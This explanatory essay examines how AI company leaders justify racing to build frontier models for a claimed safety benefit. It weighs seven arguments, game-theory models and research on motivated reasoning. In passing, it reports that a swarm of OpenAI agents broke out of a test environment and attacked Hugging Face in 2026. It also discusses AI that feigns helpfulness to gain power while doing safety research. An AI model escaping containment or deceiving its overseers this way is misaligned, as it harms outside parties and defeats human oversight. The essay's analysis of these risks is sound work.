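# How AI Lab Leaders Justify Racing for a Future Safety Benefit, and How to Check Their Reasoning for Bias

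## What AI company leaders say about racing and safety

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Leaders and senior researchers at several of these companies say the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly the death of everyone. Some of them also say that building it themselves makes the catastrophe less likely. They earn a great deal of money from this work, and if they are wrong, they are adding to the danger they warn about.

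*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into whether AI systems really try to do what people want) at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The post supported Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was resigning and who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger and Coxon held much the same view of the danger, but Coxon concluded that the work was indefensible, while Hubinger defended the company's efforts.

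"Racing" here means developing AI faster than one would without rivals, in order to lead or keep up. A company that builds frontier models is not racing in this sense if it would have gone just as fast alone. Capabilities work is research that makes AI models able to do more, as distinct from research that makes them safer. The line between the two is unclear, so a company with an interest in how its projects are classified has some freedom in how it describes them. For example, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts training a model on people's ratings of its answers as safety research, while acknowledging that the technique also creates economic value and that others dispute the label.

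### The companies and their stated reasons

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the fullest safety rationale of any company leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the total risk below what it would be without that company. It can do this through what he calls a "race to the top", competition in which a leading company's safety practices spread to its rivals. For example, he says that when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

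Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean setting an example and letting market pressure push other companies to follow it. He explicitly denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind, which is how critics often interpret it. He also concedes that the method works better for the company in front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field". The denial and the concession are consistent, because speed is not part of the method as he defines it, but how well the method works depends on having a lead, and a company has to keep moving quickly to hold one.

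OpenAI's chief scientist set out the company's reasoning in *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026. Pachocki (2026) says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue AI agents in real time. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and calls the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". He also says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he says he is not endorsing a great acceleration as the right collective choice for the field. This is close to a textbook statement of racing, because the company is doing what it thinks it must do to keep up even though its chief scientist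 is not sure that everyone should be doing it.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX, follows Elon Musk's reasoning. On October 20, 2026, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that nobody can halt the global competition alone. The choice is then between watching and taking part, and taking part at least gives a builder some means of correcting the technology's course. That account comes from a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In the same conversation Musk proposed that rival laboratories check one another's models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026).

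In August, Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relayed a cruder version from the news site The Information. Musk reportedly told staff of Cursor, a firm that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI will inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first. Landymore objects that if loss of control is inevitable, it hardly matters who gets there first. In the October interview, Musk says that builders should instil truth-seeking and curiosity deep in the model. This suggests a possible answer, since who builds first could matter a good deal if the first builder's choices outlast its control. It is unclear whether they would, and the August report is second-hand.

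Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In their September 2026 statements, its leaders did not argue that speed brings safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder, said that capabilities must not get ahead of safeguards, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that the only race Google wants to join is the one to get the technology right. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* report. Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, came closest to arguing for continued development. They wrote that the industry can keep developing stronger models provided it designs them so that people can still follow the models' reasoning. They did not claim that building stronger models reduces risk.

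Unlike the leaders above, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defends competition as a source of safety without claiming that the world is safer if Meta in particular is ahead. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on September 16 his view that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe. In a statement covered by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he pointed to legal liability and to Meta's own delay of several months in releasing its Muse agent. He also said that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement".

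### The position in December 2026

Most of these leaders now call for slower progress, but they reject a full stop and continue to build. The turning point was the September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) proposed "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He said explicitly that this does not mean halting model training. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, followed by governments worldwide. Altman promised to adopt the evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind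 call* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg declined to join but accepted that individual firms could pause over safety concerns. By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on self-improvement. He still called a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

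OpenAI also commits to caution while pursuing more capable AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits the company to slowing or stopping work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and repeats its aim of building automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Fortune (2026) noted that he published this alongside a company report that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

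The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Walter Isaacson, who has interviewed many of the people building AI, similarly found that they feel trapped in a race none of them can pause, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). This explains the companies' behaviour but does not settle whether it is justified, and a company that preferred not to slow down would give the same explanation.

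### A cost now, a benefit later, and a speaker who gains

The rationales from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI start from different premises, but all three justify early harm by a later benefit. Each stronger model pushes rivals to respond, and accidents have already happened. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The benefit depends on things going to plan, and it is measured against what would have happened if the company had not acted, which nobody can observe. The people making these arguments also gain if others accept them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

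Many sound arguments have this structure. A surgeon who recommends an operation proposes a certain injury now for a probable benefit later, and collects a fee. Patients reasonably accept such advice, partly because hospitals have done the operation thousands of times and counted who recovered. No such count exists for the arrival of superintelligence. The structure is a reason to check the argument extra carefully, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

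The speaker's interest also does not always favour speed. AI stocks fell in the week of Amodei's proposal, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. But a slowdown that binds every company would cost a leading company much less than slowing down alone. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Inferring bias from a speaker's interest therefore requires first working out whether that interest favours speed or a slowdown, which is not obvious for the statements of autumn 2026.

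### Four different accusations

Critics of the companies tend to conflate four things that require different evidence. For example, an executive might say that the company must train a stronger model soon to defend people against other AI systems.

The executive may be lying by saying this without believing it. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, came close to making this charge when, according to Curi and colleagues, he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The evidence for a lie is a difference between public statements and private ones, in emails or instructions to lobbyists.

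Or the executive may have weighed the matter fairly and still got it wrong, perhaps because stronger models help attackers more than defenders. Examining the executive's motives would not reveal that mistake. Finding it would require comparing how much the models help each side.

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence. An executive who reasons this way is sincere but applies uneven standards, quickly accepting a study that favours faster training while searching for flaws in one that counts against it. This may produce a self-serving belief, which a person holds more strongly than the evidence warrants because it benefits them.

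Rationalizing an act means justifying it with a reason that did not cause it. If the company would have trained the model anyway, for revenue, then defence did not produce the decision, even if the executive's claims about defence are sincere and true. The Cursor meeting shows how hard this is to judge from outside. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), which relies on five anonymous insiders cited by The Information, reports that the purchase was meant to help catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk reportedly gave the safety reason at the same meeting. The commercial motive could have been enough by itself, but the safety motive may still have contributed to the decision. To find out, one would need to know what Musk would have done with only one of these motives.

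More than one of these labels can apply to the same statement, since people can come to believe what they first offered as an excuse. A claim can also be true even if it comes from motivated reasoning or rationalization. Anthropic raised the possibility of its own bias in 2023, writing that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It was referring to its forecast that AI would progress rapidly and transform society, not to the claim that its own participation makes the outcome safer.

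### How an experiment isolates a motive

If a survey found that AI executives believe in the safety benefits of building AI more than outsiders do, their interests might have shaped their beliefs, or people who already held those beliefs might have been more likely to take the jobs. Observation alone cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

Random assignment removes the second explanation. An experimenter gives everyone the same evidence about a disputed question, then flips a coin for each participant to decide who will earn money if one answer wins. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on prior beliefs, the two groups start out alike on average, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the group that stands to earn money ends up more convinced of that answer, the incentive caused it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to run Anthropic, so these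 experiments can show that interests bias beliefs in general, and by how much in a particular setting, but not whether any one leader is biased.

The effect size measures how much two groups differ. Researchers usually express it as d or g, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ (g includes a small correction for small samples). If both groups' scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average person in the paid group is more convinced than about 69% of the unpaid group. If d is 0.2, the figure is 58%, a difference that is hard to notice in any individual but still important across many decisions.

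Publication bias tends to inflate published effect sizes, because journals publish positive results more often and researchers never submit many of their null results. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and many teams each test it with 25 people per group. A team needs to observe an effect of at least 0.57 to reach statistical significance, and only about one in ten will do so, by luck. If journals publish only those teams' papers, every published estimate will be at least 0.57, nearly three times the true effect, even though no one cheated. Larger samples reduce the problem. So does preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, which makes a missing or altered result easier to spot.

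## The arguments for racing and what each depends on

Company leaders and their supporters repeatedly make seven arguments that building frontier AI quickly makes the world safer. Each needs to be assessed separately, because one can fail while another holds. The forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks companies to state which reasons they rely on and to name verifiable observations that would make them consider stopping. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely falls short of this request, because it depends on a change in the company's beliefs and names nothing an outsider could observe. An argument that no observation could count against would deserve little trust here, given how much the speakers gain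 from it. Whether the companies have kept to their arguments is a separate question from whether the arguments are sound.

### 1. Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its own existence. The argument in its 2023 statement runs roughly as follows:

1. The most serious safety problems may appear only in AI systems close to human ability.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models, and all of them may behave differently as models grow.
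3. Safety researchers therefore need access to frontier models.
4. To get that access, they need an organisation that builds such models and also puts safety first.
5. So a safety-minded organisation should build frontier models.

Anthropic adds that if future models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Amodei similarly wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not deceive or act in the world in any coherent way.

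The weak step is going from needing access to a model to needing to build one. Researchers can study a model that someone else built, as the embedded evaluators now working inside Anthropic do. Anthropic would probably answer that outsiders depend on a company's permission, and that someone also needs the practical knowledge to put safety findings into real systems quickly. That seems right, but it justifies only being close to the frontier, not being ahead. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research before releasing it, and began releasing models once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

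Amodei follows his remark about bacteria by calling today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, listed 39 projects he wanted to see, many of them ready to start. By both accounts, researchers have a large backlog of safety questions they could answer with existing models, and such a backlog counts against building stronger ones for research.

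### 2. A careful leader pulls rivals up

This is Amodei's race to the top, with its assumptions written out:

1. A leading company can adopt a safer practice and still compete.
2. Recruits, customers and journalists reward the company for it.
3. Rivals then adopt practices that they would otherwise have skipped.
4. The safety gained this way outweighs the risk the company adds by speeding up the field.
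5. So a careful company does good by competing at or near the front.

Amodei says the method still works for a company that is not in the lead, only less powerfully, and that rivals can also adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them. Karnofsky thinks the important factor is the "safety tax", the field's term for the competitive disadvantage of being careful. He says a company that makes good choices can get very large safety benefits for a very small tax. Other companies will then copy the measure because it puts them at little disadvantage.

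It is hard to tell what rivals would have done anyway. One example is responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. A commenter in the discussion *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* doubted that OpenAI would have written its version without Anthropic, but believed that the idea began with METR, an independent evaluator, so OpenAI might have adopted it from METR. OpenAI might otherwise have spent the same effort on other safety work. Credit for less prominent practices is probably even harder to assign.

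A strong competitor could also make its rivals less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced one another and could choose an unsafe option that was faster and paid better. They often chose it even when the risk to themselves was highest, and falling behind made them more likely to choose it. If companies behave the same way, a careful company that pulls ahead gives those behind it a reason to neglect safety. But companies have lawyers, safety staff and reputations, so the experiment is only suggestive.

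A defender can reply that a trailing company may adopt a safety measure even under pressure if the burden is small, which is why filters and published test results spread well. But going slower is the most burdensome precaution, so by this reasoning it should spread least. The dates when companies adopted each practice would help test the race-to-the-top argument. Evidence that rivals started a practice before the supposed leader did, or that the leader's burdensome practices stayed uncopied for years, would count against it.

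### 3. Someone less careful would lead otherwise

1. Frontier AI will arrive at nearly the same time whether or not this company builds it.
2. The company in front when AI becomes dangerous will have a large influence on what happens.
3. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise be in front.
4. So the company reduces risk by competing for the lead.

The idea has long divided people who worry about AI. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four ways to reduce that risk, but concedes that its audience often assumes such projects do more harm than good.

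Karnofsky gives the best defence. He thinks many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so many critics are wrong to picture companies that all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He thinks these players would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome that slowing in itself but thinks the loss of careful people would outweigh it. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder.

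Any company can argue that a less careful one would lead if it withdrew, but this is false for the least careful company, since any company that replaced it would be more careful. The argument also has the same form as a familiar excuse, that an act does no harm because someone else would have done it anyway. Psychologists have run experiments on how people use this excuse.

Evidence about what rivals want has also changed since Karnofsky spoke. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. By September, Altman and Musk had also endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress. Karnofsky could fairly answer that agreeing to a hypothetical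 pause commits no one to anything, and that Zuckerberg declined to do even that. Much stronger evidence against his argument would be rivals delaying their own models when a careful company delays one of its own.

### Why unbiased companies might still race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of what companies would do in this situation if they reasoned perfectly. In the model, being first to AGI is enormously valuable, and unsafe development could end in catastrophe. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down.

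In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms until their number passes a critical level. Beyond that level, the possible losses outweigh the possible gains once each is weighted by its probability, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

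Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for every firm, and that winning is worth 100 to a firm if there is no catastrophe. Even a firm that is certain to win has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if rivals will build it regardless, a firm that stays out has an expected value of −80, while a firm that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning has an expected value of −80 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = −65. Joining is better for the firm even if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe to 45%, which lowers its expected value to about −76. Everyone outside the industry also bears the extra five percentage points of risk, but gets no share of the winner's gain.

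The firms in this model race without deceiving themselves, so an executive who warns of catastrophe while spending billions to build AI may be responding correctly to the incentives. The combination is not in itself evidence of motivated reasoning. It also makes sense for such an executive to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each. But the firms in the model race for the prize, and their racing adds to the danger. The model therefore explains why companies race, but it doesn't support the claim that their racing makes anyone safer. The closest it comes is the finding, according to UChicago Harris, that a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could improve outcomes and make private firms more cautious. Anthropic resembles such a project in its stated aims, but it also competes for the prize.

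Other models give similar results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a firm that comes second has no control over the outcome, and firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Raising the catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which they race. In the illustrative baseline of Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule bound all three, the pace that best served their own joint interests would take 69 months and carry a 6% chance of catastrophe.

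How rivals respond when one company holds back alone is less clear. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Karnofsky expects rivals to celebrate if one company holds back. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a small step back by one company and respond only partly to a large one.

Fudenberg and Koh find that beliefs about rivals can determine whether firms race to disaster. They model two firms that each know how the risk grows as the technology advances. If each firm can see at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, they stop in time whenever the danger eventually outweighs the extra profit. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. In the version of the model where each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, this can also happen when they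 have too little trust in each other's rationality. So a company that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless can help create the race it fears. It is therefore important to get the facts about rivals right, which is also a reason to let outsiders verify who has slowed down.

### 4. A lead can buy time for caution later

1. A company can build a lead over its closest rival.
2. The lead will last until models become dangerous.
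3. The company will recognise that moment and spend its lead on safety work instead of extending it.
4. The extra months of caution will reduce risk by more than the earlier racing increased it.
5. So racing now makes the world safer later.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time for safety work might be available in different scenarios. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a lead secured by the US government might allow one to three. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, which it could use to get AI systems into good enough shape to take over the work, though the result might be "janky". This last plan is the strongest argument for building a lead, since it needs no treaty or government help.

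The timing of safety research matters. Suppose a company speeds up the whole field by six months to gain a three-month lead. Safety researchers lose time overall, but they may still benefit if a month spent with nearly dangerous models is worth more than two months spent with weak ones. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that it might be. He also thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, although he was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, not for one company using up its lead.

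The leads may be too short for any of this. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written with the early 2026 industry in mind, two strong rivals trail the leader by only one month. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve its successors, but Lifland estimates that even this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

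Greenblatt's plan partly withstands this criticism. A "very small" risk is a demanding standard, and a few well-used months could still take the risk from high to moderate, since the first months of caution might achieve more than later ones. The harder problem is that a company might not use its lead for caution, because doing so means giving up the advantage it raced for. The argument would be weaker if a leading company's own tests showed serious danger and the company kept accelerating, or if the gap between the top companies shrank to a few weeks.

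### 5. Building now avoids a sudden jump

People call computing power that exists but is not yet in use for AI development an "overhang".

1. Chips and data centres keep accumulating whether or not companies train stronger models.
2. After a pause, developers could put the spare capacity to use at once, and capabilities would jump.
3. Society and safety researchers would cope worse with a jump than with the same progress in small steps.
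4. So steady development now is safer than stopping and restarting.

A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* warns that a long pause would require denying computing power and know-how to everyone in the world, that this would become harder as chips improved and knowledge spread, and that a large overhang would build up in the meantime.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a company that slows down reaches each later stage with more of it. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capabilities work, from 50% to 25%, therefore lengthens his 18-month period to only 22 months. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. But in both cases companies are catching up with the old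 trend, and the argument depends on them leaping past it, which would be more alarming.

Delay reduces risk in Gan's baseline because safety research continues during it. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. If he sets the rate of safety learning to zero, delay only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models, and there is no reason to slow down. So the overhang argument depends largely on how much researchers can learn about safety while capabilities stand still. Amodei thinks they could have learned little in 2023 but could learn a great deal now. If he is right, the argument was stronger in 2023 than it is today.

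The assumption that chips would accumulate even during a slowdown is also questionable, because companies that release stronger models earn revenue and attract investment, and spend much of that money on data centres. If chip orders fell sharply during a slowdown, that would count against the argument, since it would mean that racing adds to the stock of computing power that makes a jump possible.

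### 6. AI will do the safety research

1. AI systems will soon match human safety researchers, and companies will be able to run enormous numbers of copies.
2. At that stage, people will still be able to get honest and useful work out of them.
3. Companies will put enough of them to work on safety and not only on capabilities.
4. People, or other AI systems they trust, will be able to tell good safety research from bad.
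5. So building such systems soon is the quickest way to solve the safety problem.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI systems about as capable as people could do millions of years of human work within months. For example, ten million copies working at human speed for three months would do 2.5 million person-years of work. He calls the wider scenario "success without dignity" and gives roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity remains as reckless as it is now.

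OpenAI's plan for automated AI researchers under human supervision relies on something similar. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* objects that this plan leaves the problem of controlling AI to another AI. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and, even taking them into account, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence.

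The most serious difficulty, which Karnofsky himself describes, is that the best strategy for an AI that wants power may be to act helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. If so, an AI's good behaviour while it does safety research is weak evidence that its conclusions are trustworthy. He answers that early systems may be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, so fairly simple precautions could get useful work from them, and that several careful companies could use their AIs to detect rogue ones.

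Even if he is right, the argument does not by itself support hurrying. Automated safety researchers would be just as useful if they arrived two years later, and human researchers would have had two more years to learn how to check them. The case for building them soon needs a separate reason, such as a reckless rival. The argument would be directly weakened if companies used most of their AI researchers to improve capabilities, or if human reviewers failed to notice errors deliberately planted in AI-written safety research.

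### 7. Authoritarian states must not be first

1. China, or another authoritarian state, will keep developing AI whatever democracies do.
2. The first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. An authoritarian state would use that advantage to do great harm.
4. Racing keeps democracies ahead, and prevents more harm than it risks.
5. So companies in democracies should race.

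One reason Amodei gives against stopping is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger version of this argument and calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that a country does better by racing whatever its opponent does. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, and the prize may be smaller than racers suppose. Perhaps most importantly, racing makes the opponent more likely to race, which a government will overlook if it treats its opponent's choice as fixed.

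Others doubt that being first matters as much as the argument requires. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slight edge in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. RAND describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make a leader's dominance permanent. The case for racing is much weaker if the first view is right.

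Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So even a strong critic of the companies keeps development as a fallback. Amodei also wants talks with China, but without pausing first, and he could reply that if China ignored the pause, it would waste part of the lead. They disagree mostly about what to try first and how much of the lead to risk in trying it.

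The argument is also about competition between countries, so it gives Anthropic no reason to outrun OpenAI, and it supports only as much speed as a democracy needs to stay ahead. If China accepted limits that others could verify, and kept to them, the argument's first premise would no longer hold. The argument would also be weaker if Chinese developers advanced mainly by copying American models, because American companies would then be setting the pace for both sides.

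### Adding up the effects for one company

Several of these arguments can be partly right at once, so a company needs some way to weigh them together. What matters is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if it acts and what would have happened if it had not. For a company deciding whether to join the frontier, a simple version is:

Net reduction in risk = s·d + e − m·k

- s is the chance that this company ends up leading because it joined.
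- d is how much lower the probability of catastrophe is if it leads, compared with whoever would have led instead.
- e is the reduction in risk from safety practices that spread to rivals.
- m is the number of months of safety work that the world loses because the company speeds up the field.
- k is the risk that each lost month adds.

Suppose s is 0.25, d is 0.10, e is 0.01, m is 12 and k is 0.002. Joining then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035 and raises it by 12 × 0.002 = 0.024, a net reduction of 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. If k is 0.004 instead, the increase doubles to 0.048, and joining raises the probability by 1.3 points overall. The two effects are equal when k is just under 0.003.

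All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument about a less careful rival is mostly about s and d. The race-to-the-top argument is about e, which would be negative if rivals cut corners when they fell behind. If the overhang argument is right, k is close to zero or even negative.

Gan's "value of a month" is close to k, and it varies widely within his scenario. If all three companies slow down together and arrive 12 months later, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%, or about 2.3 points a month. That makes k 0.023, more than ten times the value in the first calculation, and a company that shortened the time available by 12 months would then do far more harm than good. With no safety learning, the same model gives a negative k. Gan presents his inputs as a scenario, not as estimates. His 12 months also fall in the most dangerous period, whereas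 a company that joined years earlier would have taken away months that mattered less for safety.

Some people estimate directly how much time a preferred winner is worth, without assigning probabilities. In *hunterjay's shortform*, hunterjay guesses that having Anthropic reach recursive self-improvement before the next best company is worth about two years, and says he made the number up. In the formula, d is then 24 times k. If s is 0.25, the better chance of a good leader is worth a quarter of those 24 months, or six months. Leaving aside the spread of any practices, joining then helps only if it speeds up the field by less than six months. So someone can strongly prefer Anthropic to its rivals and still conclude that it should not have joined.

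Inputs this uncertain leave a lot of room for bias. In the calculation where joining adds 1.3 points of risk, an executive could shade every input by a fifth in favor of joining (s to 0.30, d to 0.12, e to 0.012, m to 9.6 and k to 0.0032). No single change looks unreasonable, but together they make joining reduce risk by 1.7 points. A hostile critic who shades the inputs of the first calculation by a fifth against joining can turn its 1.1-point reduction into a 1.1-point increase.

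## How interests shape beliefs

In the example above, an executive made joining the race look safe by shading five uncertain inputs by a fifth each. Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing whether people do this sort of thing without noticing. Their experiments support a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person gains if a question has one answer and not another.
2. The evidence is ambiguous enough that a reasonable person could give either answer.
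3. The person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence in a way that favours the answer they want.
4. They come to hold that answer sincerely, and it feels to them like an impartial judgment.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the classic account of how motives affect reasoning. Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer still try to be rational and to build a case that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer, and sometimes combine these into new theories. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their successes than their failures, and then think of reasons why their personality suits academic work. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they could have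 made the opposite case if they had wanted to believe it.

The need for a plausible case also limits the bias. In Kunda's account, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. So an interest should have the most influence where the evidence is thin or mixed.

Suppose the head of an AI company wonders how much its first big release sped up the field. She remembers two rivals that already had similar models in testing, and a competitor who told her that the release changed nothing. She does not think of the investor who doubled his spending the week after. Everything she remembers is true, and she concludes that the effect was small.

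Kunda was also answering critics who argued in the 1970s that people could reach self-serving conclusions without wanting to, simply because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. This objection applies to a 1954 study of a rough football match between Princeton and Dartmouth. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts that each team's supporters counted fewer of its fouls than the opposing supporters did. But the students may have arrived at the match with different beliefs about which team played fairly, so the more convincing experiments assign participants' interests at random.

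### Weighing the same evidence

In a 1979 experiment, also recounted by Babcock and colleagues, researchers told participants that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and asked how much the second person should get. Participants said $35.24 on average when they were cast as the person who had worked ten hours, and $30.29 when the other person had. Paying by the hour would give $35.71, and paying both people equally would give $25. Both rules are defensible, but participants leaned further towards hourly pay when it favoured them.

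In the best-known experiments, two participants take opposite sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of case materials. They know that a judge has set an award based on the same materials, but they aren't told that it was $30,560. They have half an hour to settle, and delay costs each side simulated legal fees. If they don't settle, the judge's award applies. Before bargaining, each participant guesses the award and earns a small reward for a close guess, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

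In the 1997 version, Babcock and colleagues recruited 98 business students. About half of the pairs first did an exercise meant to reduce the bias. In the 26 pairs that did not, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants' guesses, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. If the two sides erred equally, each shifted its estimate by almost $11,000, more than a third of the actual award. An executive who skewed the inputs to the racing argument by a similar proportion would change them by far more than is needed to reverse its conclusion.

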